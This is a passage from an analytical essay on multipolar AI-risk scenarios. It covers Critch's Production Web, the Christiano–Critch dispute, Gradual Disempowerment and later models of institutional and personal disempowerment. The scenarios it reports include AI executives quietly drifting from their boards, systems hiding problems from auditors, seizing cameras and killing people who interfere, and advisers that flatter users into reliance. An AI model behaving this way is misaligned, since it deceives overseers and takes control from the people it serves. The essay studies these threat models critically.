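Even where selection pushes in a known direction, it may be too slow to determine the outcome. Savings rates are a simple example, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later used in his dispute with Critch.

Suppose everyone earns the same return r on their wealth. Investor i saves a share sᵢ of that return and spends the rest, while the economy as a whole saves a share s. The investor's wealth then grows at a rate of rsᵢ and total wealth grows at a rate of rs. Over t years, with continuous growth, total wealth is multiplied by:

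G = e^(rst)

The investor's wealth is multiplied by e^(rsᵢt), which is the same as G^(sᵢ/s). The investor's share of total wealth is their own wealth divided by the total, so it is multiplied by:

G^(sᵢ/s) ÷ G = G^(sᵢ/s − 1)

If the investor saves at the same rate as everyone else, the exponent is zero and their share never changes. Suppose instead that two investors each start with 1% of the wealth in an economy that saves 20%. The first saves 30%, which gives an exponent of 0.5, and the second saves 10%, which gives −0.5. When the economy has grown fourfold, the first investor's share has doubled to 2% and the second's has halved to 0.5%. The table adds a third investor who saves 22%, and shows how long each stage takes if the economy grows by 3% a year.

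| Economy grows by a factor of | Saves 30% | Saves 22% | Saves 10% | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.15% | 0.5% | 47 |
| 16 | 4.0% | 1.32% | 0.25% | 94 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 1.58% | 0.1% | 156 |

The equation assumes that s stays constant, which is nearly true while the investors are small. The assumption fails if they own most of the economy. Suppose the first two investors own everything, half each. By the time the spender's wealth has doubled, the saver's has grown eightfold, because it grows three times as fast. The economy is then five times as large and the saver owns 80% of it. With s fixed at 20%, the equation would give the saver 112%. But s rises as the saver's share grows, so that share grows more and more slowly.

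Selection favours both investors who save 30% and those who save 22%, but at very different speeds. The 30% saver's share doubles in 47 years. The 22% saver's share doubles only after the economy has grown by a factor of 1,024, which would take about 234 years. The fortune would probably pass through eight or nine generations in that time, and a single extravagant heir could undo the effect. If the economy grew by 30% a year, the 22% saver's share would double in only 26 years, and one person could easily keep the same habits throughout. Predicting who will end up owning the economy therefore requires estimates of how fast it will grow and how long people's savings habits last.

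Speed matters in the same way for firms, because new inefficiency keeps appearing. Suppose that each year 1% of the efficient firms in an industry become wasteful, perhaps because a founder retires and a careless son takes over. Competition closes some fraction c of the wasteful firms each year, and efficient ones take their place. If w is the share of firms that are wasteful, it stops changing when as many firms leave that group as join it:

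cw = 0.01(1 − w)

If competition closes 20% of wasteful firms a year, about 5% of firms will be wasteful at any time. If it closes 5% a year, the figure is about 17%. If it closes 1% a year, half of the firms will be wasteful, however long the industry has been competitive.

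## The Production Web story and the dispute over its missing steps

Selection among firms also drives the best-known story in which AI wipes out humanity without any single agent causing it. Critch told it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post for researchers who study existential risk from AI. A "multipolar" future has several AI-enabled powers rather than one dominant power.

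Critch's example of a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group always has people at the front choosing the route and people at the back following, but who fills each role changes. Critch adds that the easiest way to keep one person out of the restaurant may be to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

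The example differs from the process Critch fears because the straggler catches up in order to have dinner with their friends. In Critch's story about AI, nobody wants the ending, so something other than a shared plan has to keep the process going.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, wrote in the comments, under the name tkgilbert, that roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions in such a process better than particular agents do. To understand a multipolar failure, one should therefore ask whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators before asking what any one firm might do. This is close to Garfinkel's point about the teacher who will give only one A, whoever the students are.

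### The Production Web and its variants

In the first version of the story, 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that lets software make plans and use ordinary language. Technology companies build it into management assistants, which study a company's cash flow and internal communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff directly. Companies that make little use of it fall behind.

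The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, buildings and power, and others can make almost anything with robots. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. The companies sell people an abundance of cheap goods. They also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail.

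Eventually even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Nobody can win a lawsuit against the companies, because antitrust policy is based on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, nobody can shut down the factories, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

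Critch then retells the story with some of the steps changed.

| Variant | Jobs that software takes over first | Payments | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | Lose track of the companies |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate and keep up | Demand detailed reports, then loosen their rules to compete for business |

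Humanity dies out in all three variants and in a fourth, 1d, in which trading programs transform the economy within about a year and then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

The variants change the realizers and keep the ending, but Critch wrote all of them, so they illustrate the ending's robustness without testing it. In every variant, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their training, and people who want to stop the companies cannot. No variant uses software that faithfully serves a company's owners, and most of the argument in the comments was about whether the ending would still occur with such software.

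A companion story, Flash War, shows how easily a retelling can hide a difference between realizers. Two countries threaten each other with annihilation, and one country's detection system wrongly reports an attack. In one version computers retaliate automatically, and in the other the people monitoring the system have public instructions to retaliate. The result is the same in both, but real people do not always follow such instructions. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it to be a false alarm. Another officer might have passed it on as an attack. Mutual threats made a catastrophe possible with either officer, but who was on duty may have mattered a great deal.

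### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch thinks that a robust agent-agnostic process probably has a control loop that keeps it going, and he wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust". In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure, which favours faster and more powerful production methods and eliminates slower ones, including those that rely on people. A company that took two days to have a person approve each contract would lose customers to rivals that sign in two seconds, until it dropped the rule or closed. Either way, fully automated companies would end up with the business.

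This loop is believable for one company that departs from the rest. But nothing in it counteracts a slowdown by all the companies together, since their customers then have no faster rival to turn to. Variant 1c partly fills this gap by adding countries that relax their rules to attract companies, so the loop works there only as long as some countries are willing to do so. The loop would explain why automation resumes after a disturbance, but not why it began.

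Competition also does not always push in the same direction. Critch mentions policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and the middle as well as to the bottom, and that predicts competition will work differently in different industries. He also does not think all RAAPs are bad, and he endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in which regulators would compete to find ways of controlling AI risks.

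An admirer of the post objected in a later review that nearly all the scenarios assume efficient markets, in which a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Large companies may stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors. That work would have to be quite thorough, because the ending requires people to lose control of nearly everything. If competition closed 5% of the companies with human oversight each year, and 1% of the other companies restored it, then by the same arithmetic as for wasteful firms, about 17% of companies would still have human oversight in the long run. With control of a sixth of the economy, people could probably still feed themselves.

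Critch treats his explanation as compatible with one in terms of agents. He says one could blame the catastrophe on many agents who each played a significant part, or on competitive pressure that gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. He compares these views to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. On the agent-focused view, a remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction. On the agent-agnostic view, a remedy is to reduce the pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

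This moderate position narrows his claim. If giving every agent the right preferences would prevent the catastrophe, the outcome depends on what the agents want as a group, though it may not depend on which companies automate first or on the aims of any one company.

Looking at the structure also does not settle how to change it. Gilbert thought the most likely route to a multipolar failure was a market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms. Critch mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle, because it can prevent companies from agreeing to slow down. Both could be right if the new grounds covered harms other than high prices, but breaking up large AI companies might well increase the pressure Critch wanted to reduce.

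### What the automated chief executive decides

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy did not see why the story showed a need for anything beyond ordinary work on single-single alignment, which means aligning one AI system with the intentions of one person or organization. To her, the management assistants seemed misaligned with their own users in the usual way. Critch asked which decision showed this. Christiano also thought the story strongly suggested misalignment, but said it was hard to point to a decision because the story described so few.

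Christiano was in effect asking for microfoundations. He agreed that competition would make companies produce and invest a great deal. But a company that served its shareholders perfectly would also automate, join the web and produce about as efficiently as the others. From competition we can predict that it will invest, but not what will happen to the eventual proceeds. If a pension fund owned an automated mining company and food became scarce, the fund could ask the company to sell some ore and buy farmland. Christiano wanted to know what an aligned chief executive would do then, and why the fund would not get its farmland. He also asked why such an executive would not tell the board where things were heading. In terms of Coleman's three steps, Critch had described the companies' situation and the final outcome, but had left out most of the decisions in between and how they combined.

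Critch answered with a story about meetings. At first the automated executive checks in regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings make the company sluggish, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board replies that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

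An invented example shows how this could work. Two companies each earn their owners £100 million a year while holding regular meetings. A company that cancels its meetings while its rival keeps them wins £30 million of profit from the rival. But without meetings, the executive makes choices that cost the owners £20 million. One company's owners then receive:

| | Rival keeps its meetings | Rival cancels them |
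|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its meetings | £100 million | £70 million |
| Company cancels them | £110 million | £80 million |

Each board does better by cancelling, whatever the other does, so both cancel and end up with £80 million instead of £100 million. The boards might then face the same choice about outside audits, and later about their right to overrule the executive. After five such rounds the owners would receive nothing, although neither board could have done better at any stage by refusing on its own.

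So Critch did supply a mechanism, and it works even if no board is careless and no executive lies. But each loss must be small compared with the business at stake. If cancelling the meetings cost the owners more than £30 million, each board would keep the meetings even if its rival cancelled its own. For the mechanism to work, the boards must therefore lose control in small steps or underestimate the loss from a step. They must also be unable to agree with each other, which is more plausible for five hundred companies than for two.

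Christiano replied that such an executive is misaligned. He wrote that keeping the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what it wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. An aligned executive would keep pursuing the owners' interests when they stopped checking, and would return their property when they asked for it.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "alignment". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. If an executive makes each decision correctly with a probability of 0.9999, its chance of getting all of a million independent decisions right is practically zero. But it would make only about a hundred mistakes, and a company can survive those if someone can still correct them. The argument works only if mistakes accumulate or if nobody can undo one of them.

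Someone else in the discussion suspected that the two men disagreed about how much work the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the executive in a couple of days, the executive would seem only slightly misaligned. If correcting it took as much human effort as training it, Christiano's description would fit better. This diagnosis seems fair, and it turns part of the dispute into a question about how much effort correction takes, which researchers could try to measure.

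Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Someone who owns shares in a factory that pollutes their town may lose more from the pollution than they gain from the shares. This shows that shareholders can be worse off even when their shares rise in value, but it does not explain how they would lose the power to sell the shares or replace the board.

Christiano also thought the story fitted badly with Critch's earlier view that single-single alignment needed less extra attention because companies want reliable products. In the story, companies adopt software that ends up giving its owners nothing. Critch answered that companies will deploy a system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors, and that this level of reliability may be far lower than humanity needs.

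### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, argued that good single-single alignment would basically block these scenarios. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two fifths of the world's output. Their governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest, competent AI advisers would warn these governments that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including them. A handful of governments could then agree to slow down, and their large lead over everyone else would allow them to do it.

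This objection targets the weak point of the control loop, which does not resist a joint slowdown. It also shifts the bargaining from Critch's many boards, which antitrust law hinders, to Shulman's few governments, which can force companies to comply. Shulman granted that this could change if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably would not. He maintained that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the danger.

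One participant offered a version of Flash War to show how aligned systems could still fail. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are aligned but bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irrevocably hand control to such incompetent systems, since an AI powerful enough for the job should be able to forecast the danger. The participant replied that leaders might see the systems do well elsewhere and wrongly assume they were good at bargaining too. That seems possible, but it attributes the handover to a misjudgment of competence rather than to competitive pressure, and some leaders might not make that mistake.

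Others thought that aligned systems could solve the bargaining problem themselves. An automated executive that foresaw where the cancelled meetings would lead could propose an agreement to the other companies, and many of their executives would be looking for one too. Kosoy similarly suggested that people could ask their existing AI systems to design more cooperative ones, though she thought Critch's argument had some merit and wanted more research on it. Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. Whether these proposals would work therefore depends on whether AI systems become good at bargaining before companies have given away too much, and Critch gives no timeline for that in his story.

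### How quickly would the savers win?

Critch also argued that companies that aim only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that want something else, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano answered that the resource-seeking companies would win "very, very slowly". He estimated that if the average savings rate were 99% and one person saved only 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

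The earlier equation for savers, which multiplies a person's share by G^(sᵢ/s − 1), can test this:

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The person would therefore keep about 69% of their original share, not half. The share would halve only after the economy grew about 28 million-fold, which would take about 580 years at 3% a year, compared with about 312 years for 10,000-fold growth. Christiano did not show his working and may have had a different model in mind. For example, if people spent 5% or 1% of their whole wealth each time the economy doubled, the person would keep 58%. On the equation's assumptions, however, his conclusion is stronger than he claimed.

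The equation assumes equal returns, fixed habits and a person too small to affect the average, and leaves out taxes and theft. Christiano noted that taxes usually transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that expropriation in war has typically shifted wealth much faster than differences in saving have.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the savings rates, and Christiano chose a small gap. He said the global savings rate was only 25% at the time. In the next table, the average savings rate stays at 99% and growth stays at 10,000-fold, while only the person's savings rate changes.

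| Person saves | Share of the world's wealth they keep | Growth of their own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% of the original | 6,900-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,070-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

Someone who keeps saving 25% loses almost their entire share but still becomes ten times richer. Whether that is a problem depends on what they need to buy. They can afford more clothes than before if robots make clothes ever more cheaply, but only about a thousandth as much farmland if its price rises in step with the world's wealth. People could run short of food this way even if every company respects their property, which would fit the end of Critch's story quite well.

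This version's weak point is its assumption of a fixed savings rate. A household that spends £75,000 a year to live comfortably saves 25% of a £100,000 income but 92.5% of a £1 million income. Christiano expected the cost of keeping people safe and comfortable to be a small part of a fast-growing economy, so owners who paid it could soon save nearly as much of their income as anyone else. People who start with substantial wealth are therefore fairly safe from losing out merely because others save more. The argument gives little reason to think that people who own nothing and live on wages would be safe.

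Critch accepted that supporting humanity takes a tiny amount of resources in the long run, but he thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be larger early on, when companies and countries are still competing for position. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture that comes to care only about efficiency makes A more productive. By the time this subculture threatens B, A's leaders can no longer suppress it, and B encourages a similar one to keep up.

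Christiano asked why the efficient subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money and wait. Critch replied by drawing on a suggestion by the researcher Wei Dai that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. If so, the parts of each culture that care only about production might cooperate with one another more easily than whole cultures do.

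Christiano tested this with an example in which the United States and China both manufacture widgets. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition would weed it out. A company that sold its methods at the best price would do well, and the United States would want it to do that too. He could not see where the special cooperation between producers would come from. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that the parts of a company best at such deals might slowly take it over. This is possible, but any two companies with something to trade could make the same deal, whatever their values. The story requires companies that compete hard enough to weed out human values and yet cooperate well enough to overpower their owners, and Critch did not explain how the same companies would do both.

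### Christiano's version

Shortly after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he described as similar to Critch's in many ways. In it, AI systems also run factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand. But Christiano says much more about why the systems behave as they do.

People can no longer judge the systems' plans, so they train the systems on results. At first, an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People respond by penalizing any fraud that later comes to light and by adding more auditors and cameras. Each repair works, and life gets better. But the systems are learning to keep problems out of the reports, which for a long time is nearly the same as preventing them. Eventually they find that they can seize the cameras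 and data centres and send themselves good reports forever, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

Competition matters here too, because although people could still shut everything down at an early stage, any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. The story is also agent-agnostic about companies, since it would go the same way if other firms had built the factories. Watkins would not have objected to this, because Christiano specifies the relevant disposition, to keep the reports looking good, and explains how training produces it.

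He also says the story would be much less frightening if progress were a good deal slower, because people would have time to solve the problems, and that it might never happen if alignment research went well. He thought alignment was harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in the story than he expected in reality. Like Critch's variants, this is still a story told by its author, but it makes clearer which replacements would change the ending.

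Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found both stories plausible and thought each depended on a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. He thought that if people fixed either failure, neither story would be very believable. Critch agreed. On that view, the structure and the agents' aims both make a difference, just as each member does in the club that needs all ten to keep its hall.

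### Studying one process at a time

Reviewers later returned to whether the problem in Critch's post is about agency. The admirer who had objected to the efficient markets called the post one of the most important ever written on AI risk, because it showed that catastrophe does not require an agent that takes over the world. "It is not about agency", the reviewer wrote, and made everyone they mentored study the post. Another reviewer agreed that the post showed there were important problems that aren't about agency, but thought the biggest problems are about agency and the post distracted from them.

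The first reviewer is right that no single agent has to plan the catastrophe, but the agents' aims could still matter. Critch thought they did, and wanted people to work on both alignment and cooperation. How much each matters is partly an empirical question, and the post offers very little evidence about it.

One sympathetic commenter therefore asked for a study of a single RAAP that would explain what causes it, what evidence shows that it exists, and how it bears on particular stories about AI risk. To study competitive pressure, researchers could look for an industry in which some firms have a person approve every deal and others leave the decision to software, then measure how much business the cautious firms lose and how quickly. They would also need to find out what boards do when they notice they are losing control, since some might bring the meetings back even if it meant losing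 business.

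## Gradual disempowerment and the mechanisms it offers

In Critch's story, companies end up with no need for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole economies, cultures and states. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over all three without any AI system plotting to take over, because individuals and institutions would hand over control one sensible step at a time.

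Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions mostly serve people today. They call this alignment, the degree to which a system, whether a computer program or a government, gives people what they want. People maintain it explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But institutions also depend on people's labour, thought and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit dependence does more than voting to keep institutions aligned, and that we overlook it because we have never seen institutions without it.

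In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Coffee is available because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers can pay for it because they earn wages too. If machines did all this work more cheaply, coffee might still be plentiful, but people without jobs or other income could not buy it. Companies would gradually produce more for whoever had money.

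"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that harmful cultural ideas have always had a natural limit, since an ideology that destroys its believers also loses its means of spreading. AI systems could pass such ideas to one another without any human believers. A mild example is Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

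Kulveit and colleagues' account of what keeps institutions serving people includes the kind of feedback loop that Elster found missing from many functional explanations. For example, a state that educates its people collects more tax, which pays for more schools. They predict that institutions will drift away from people's interests when AI breaks such loops. The prediction is agent-agnostic, because they expect that leaders who resist the pressure will be replaced by leaders who don't.

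### How a state could stop needing its citizens

For states, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems do most of the work, so the government gets most of its revenue from AI profits.
2. Educating citizens and keeping them productive no longer pays for itself.
3. AI systems replace soldiers, police officers and clerks, who could have refused orders, and help the government to stop protests before they grow.
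4. The government therefore risks less by ignoring citizens or taking away their rights.
5. States that still rely on people fall behind their rivals, which puts pressure on them to automate too.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a government spends £1 billion a year on universities, whose graduates produce an extra £5 billion a year. If it taxes this at 30%, it collects £1.5 billion, more than it spent. If competition from AI cuts the graduates' extra output to £500 million, it collects only £150 million. The government would then have no financial reason to fund universities, but it might still fund them if voters wanted it to, so the second step does little harm unless votes also stop influencing what governments do.

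The example of pensioners suggests that votes can achieve a good deal even when the voters are not economically useful. Most pensioners no longer work and very few could serve in an army, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the state still needs pensioners' children, and that workers support pensions because they expect to retire. The comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason to doubt that implicit dependence explains most of what states do for people.

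Kulveit and colleagues object that taxing AI companies to pay everyone a basic income would make people depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. A government could then threaten to stop the payments. They call this a shifted burden, because the basic income would protect people economically only as long as something else protected them from the state.

### The evidence from oil states

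The main real-world evidence for these steps comes from rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues rely on a 1987 book about the Arab world edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. On this account, governments that do not need to tax their citizens face less political engagement from them and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and social elites.

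This comparison is useful, but it is weak evidence. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one that taxes its citizens heavily. Oil money may therefore do more to preserve existing forms of government than to make governments ignore their citizens. If so, democracies that receive AI profits might well remain democracies.

In another respect, the comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because oil revenue replaces taxes but not soldiers or officials, while AI could eventually replace all three.

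The comparison also supports only part of the conclusion. In an oil-rich monarchy, the king may not need his subjects, but a person still holds power. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that most people could lose power to a few than for the claim that everyone could lose it.

### Why would the people at the top lose power?

In the online discussion that followed the paper, one critic argued that companies broadly serve their shareholders even though most shareholders have little idea what their companies do from day to day, and even chief executives often don't understand the details. People are still happy to buy shares, and the critic thought AI-run companies might serve shareholders in the same way. The critic expected power to end up with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, and asked what would take it away from all of them.

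The critic also wondered why voters and politicians would not react. If people were starving while their government built golden statues of AI gods, a candidate who promised to stop building them would surely do well. AI-generated media might persuade voters to prefer the statues, but once it had persuaded the first tenth, why would the rest do nothing? The critic asked for one simple story in which every step was plausible and the AI systems ended up in control.

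One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this, but could still imagine serious disempowerment in a world much like ours. The author expected limits on AI rights to be the most important safeguard and the first to weaken. Weaker limits could supply the missing step, since an AI system that could own property could keep a company's profits. But shareholders would lose money from that change, so their allowing it would need an explanation. The author also cared about gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a deliberate AI takeover more likely, which is a more modest claim than the paper's.

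Another author thought the critics overestimated how much control individuals have now. Prime ministers and chief executives spend much of their time serving the institutions they lead, and get money and status in return. An institution could therefore take a course none of its leaders would have chosen. That seems true, but it does not explain how the leaders would lose their money and status.

A third author offered a simple model in which two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, compete for a week and only the more powerful one survives. Team A's people tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's people give the same instruction but add the condition that they must stay in charge. The author predicted that team A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

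A second critic saw no reason why only one team should survive, and thought that staying in charge need not cost much. If team B's AI is aligned, it can seek power exactly as team A's does and leave people to decide how to use the resources later. If it is not yet aligned, the cost is larger. Suppose team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and stops for a month to work on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. Its chance of winning with an aligned AI is then:

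1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

Without the delay and the risk of failure, it would have been about half. This is a serious loss, but it happens only once. If team B lost 10% of its power once, it would keep 90% of its strength relative to team A. If staying in charge reduced its strength by 1% every week, it would have only 35% left after two years and would keep getting weaker. The critic thought the main disagreement was whether the loss would recur, and the paper does not show that it would.

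Someone else suggested that voters might not react even if their AI advisers were faithful, because people who don't want to question a cherished belief may get advisers that leave it alone. But other people would want to hear the bad news and would act on it. If only one person in a hundred did so, those few would keep their influence while most people lost theirs, so this too leads to concentrated power.

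80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing a career, gives a more believable reason why leaders would fail to intervene. The first leaders to adopt AI benefit because their firms make more money or they win more elections. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy, so boards might stop intervening. However, a falling share price can deter a board only while shareholders own the company and care about its profits, so the shareholders in this scenario still have power. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely any of these scenarios is.

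### Jedlička's missing mechanisms

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues also underestimate how ordinary people would respond. He objects that all their feedback loops amplify the risk. For example, companies that profit from AI lobby for looser rules, which bring them more profit. He finds no loops that reduce the risk, such as one in which job losses anger people so much that they force the government to restrict AI. He considers the scenario technologically deterministic because in it technology changes society while people look on.

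He proposes five groups of social mechanisms that could redirect events. The last column of the table adds what each would have to achieve to prevent permanent disempowerment.

| Mechanism | One of Jedlička's examples | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A false rumour causes a run on a sound bank | Fear of AI leads to restrictions before people lose the power to impose them |
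| Mobilization | English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12 | Protesters win rules that outlast their bargaining power |
| Path dependence | An 1846 law settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges | Early rules keep people in key posts and become costly to reverse |
| Differences between countries | The EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States | Countries that keep people in control can withstand their rivals |
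| Attachment and resistance | Children bond with robots, while other people resent being told what to do | The people who resist prevail over those who are attached |

These mechanisms can also work together. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, in conflict with people who have lost their work or independence to it. People's beliefs about AI would matter as much as its actual effects. Public anger at AI over layoffs would be real even if bad management had caused them.

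He calls the extreme case a social singularity. Writers on AI often use "singularity" for a point at which technological progress becomes so fast that it transforms society. A social singularity occurs when people react to the expected arrival of such technology strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before a technological singularity and prevent it. Predicting disempowerment might then help to prevent it, unlike a rumour that a bank will fail, which can cause the failure.

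Jedlička is right that the paper gives conflict little space, but he overstates the complaint about feedback. Elections, strikes and revolts let people push back against institutions that harm them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss each one and argue that AI would weaken it. Their treatment of revolt is brief, as Jedlička says, and relies on the government having automated its security forces in time.

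That timing largely determines whether his mechanisms would change the outcome or only the path to it. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which he mentions, lasted almost five months and won limits on how studios use AI. It worked because the studios needed writers, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, and a strike would achieve very little if studios could manage without them. Similarly, a movement that arose while governments still needed human soldiers might win a law that kept people in the army, but twenty years later it might only make the loss of power more violent.

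Even a restriction won early would have to last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more a restriction costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and that countries with strict rules could fall behind those without them. This is a problem for a country that acts alone, but selection among states is slow, and rich countries have often kept costly labour laws for decades while trading with countries that lack them.

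Jedlička does not claim to know how the conflicts would end. He accepts that a government might crush a revolt and emerge stronger, that events might follow the gradual story for years before unrest interrupted them, and that some paths would still end in disempowerment. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a much weaker one to doubt that it would end in disempowerment.

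### Three attempts to fill in the steps

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to explain how governments would lose the ability to overrule AI systems. Systems that select information to attract attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow problems. Officials want quick answers, and human deliberation looks like delay, so they delegate more decisions to AI. Experts on slow problems leave or move to emergency work. Fewer officials can then judge the AI's recommendations, so the government delegates even more.

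Sahoo represents the loss of capacity with this equation:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

Here D is the share of decisions that officials make without human deliberation, and U is 1 if the capacity to deliberate goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. If officials delegate everything, this capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. In Sahoo's simulations, the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other rates of loss. Standard remedies, such as registers where people can contest AI decisions, delay this point but do not prevent it.

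In the equation, capacity can only fall or stay the same, so a government cannot rebuild its expertise by hiring or training people. If training restored a tenth of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 37% of its original level even with complete delegation, instead of disappearing. Whether that would be enough to overrule an AI system is a separate question.

Sahoo's evidence is weak too. Sahoo's sources for the rate at which unused skills fade include a 2009 article titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Sahoo also reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. These figures cannot all be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007.

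The model supports only the possibility that delegation leads to a loss of the ability to contest decisions. It describes institutions "without requiring agent-level specification", so it contains no officials who might notice the problem and act differently. Sahoo acknowledges that the model cannot represent revolutions or sudden collapses, the events Jedlička thinks are missing.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a single person and an AI adviser that can only talk. The person follows the advice in some share e of their decisions. Certain messages, such as flattering ones, make the person rely on the adviser more. If reliance does not fade, each such message changes it as follows:

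next round's e = e + η(1 − e)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance. Oberman assumes that the adviser's training rewards it for the user's approval, and that people who rely on an adviser approve of it more. In one example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval now. Starting from no reliance, it raises e by 0.01, which earns about 0.01 points in every later round. If the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before, it needs fifteen later rounds to recover the cost. The best strategy is therefore to give plain answers in a session of fifteen rounds, and to begin by building reliance in a session of sixteen.

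This model supplies a mechanism by which using AI advice could lead people to lose control over their own decisions. It could also help explain why a minister or chief executive fails to react, since they might gradually come to trust the adviser more than anyone else. A company could remove the incentive by wiping the adviser's memory often enough, though this would not undo what the user had already done on its advice. But the adviser in the model pursues approval instead of the user's interests, so the model does not show that people would lose control to well-aligned systems. Oberman also claims the results only for single relationships, not for whole societies.

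Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such deference in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The conversations came from Claude.ai, the chatbot site of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. The team used AI models to classify conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, some users asked dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the replies word for word.

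| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

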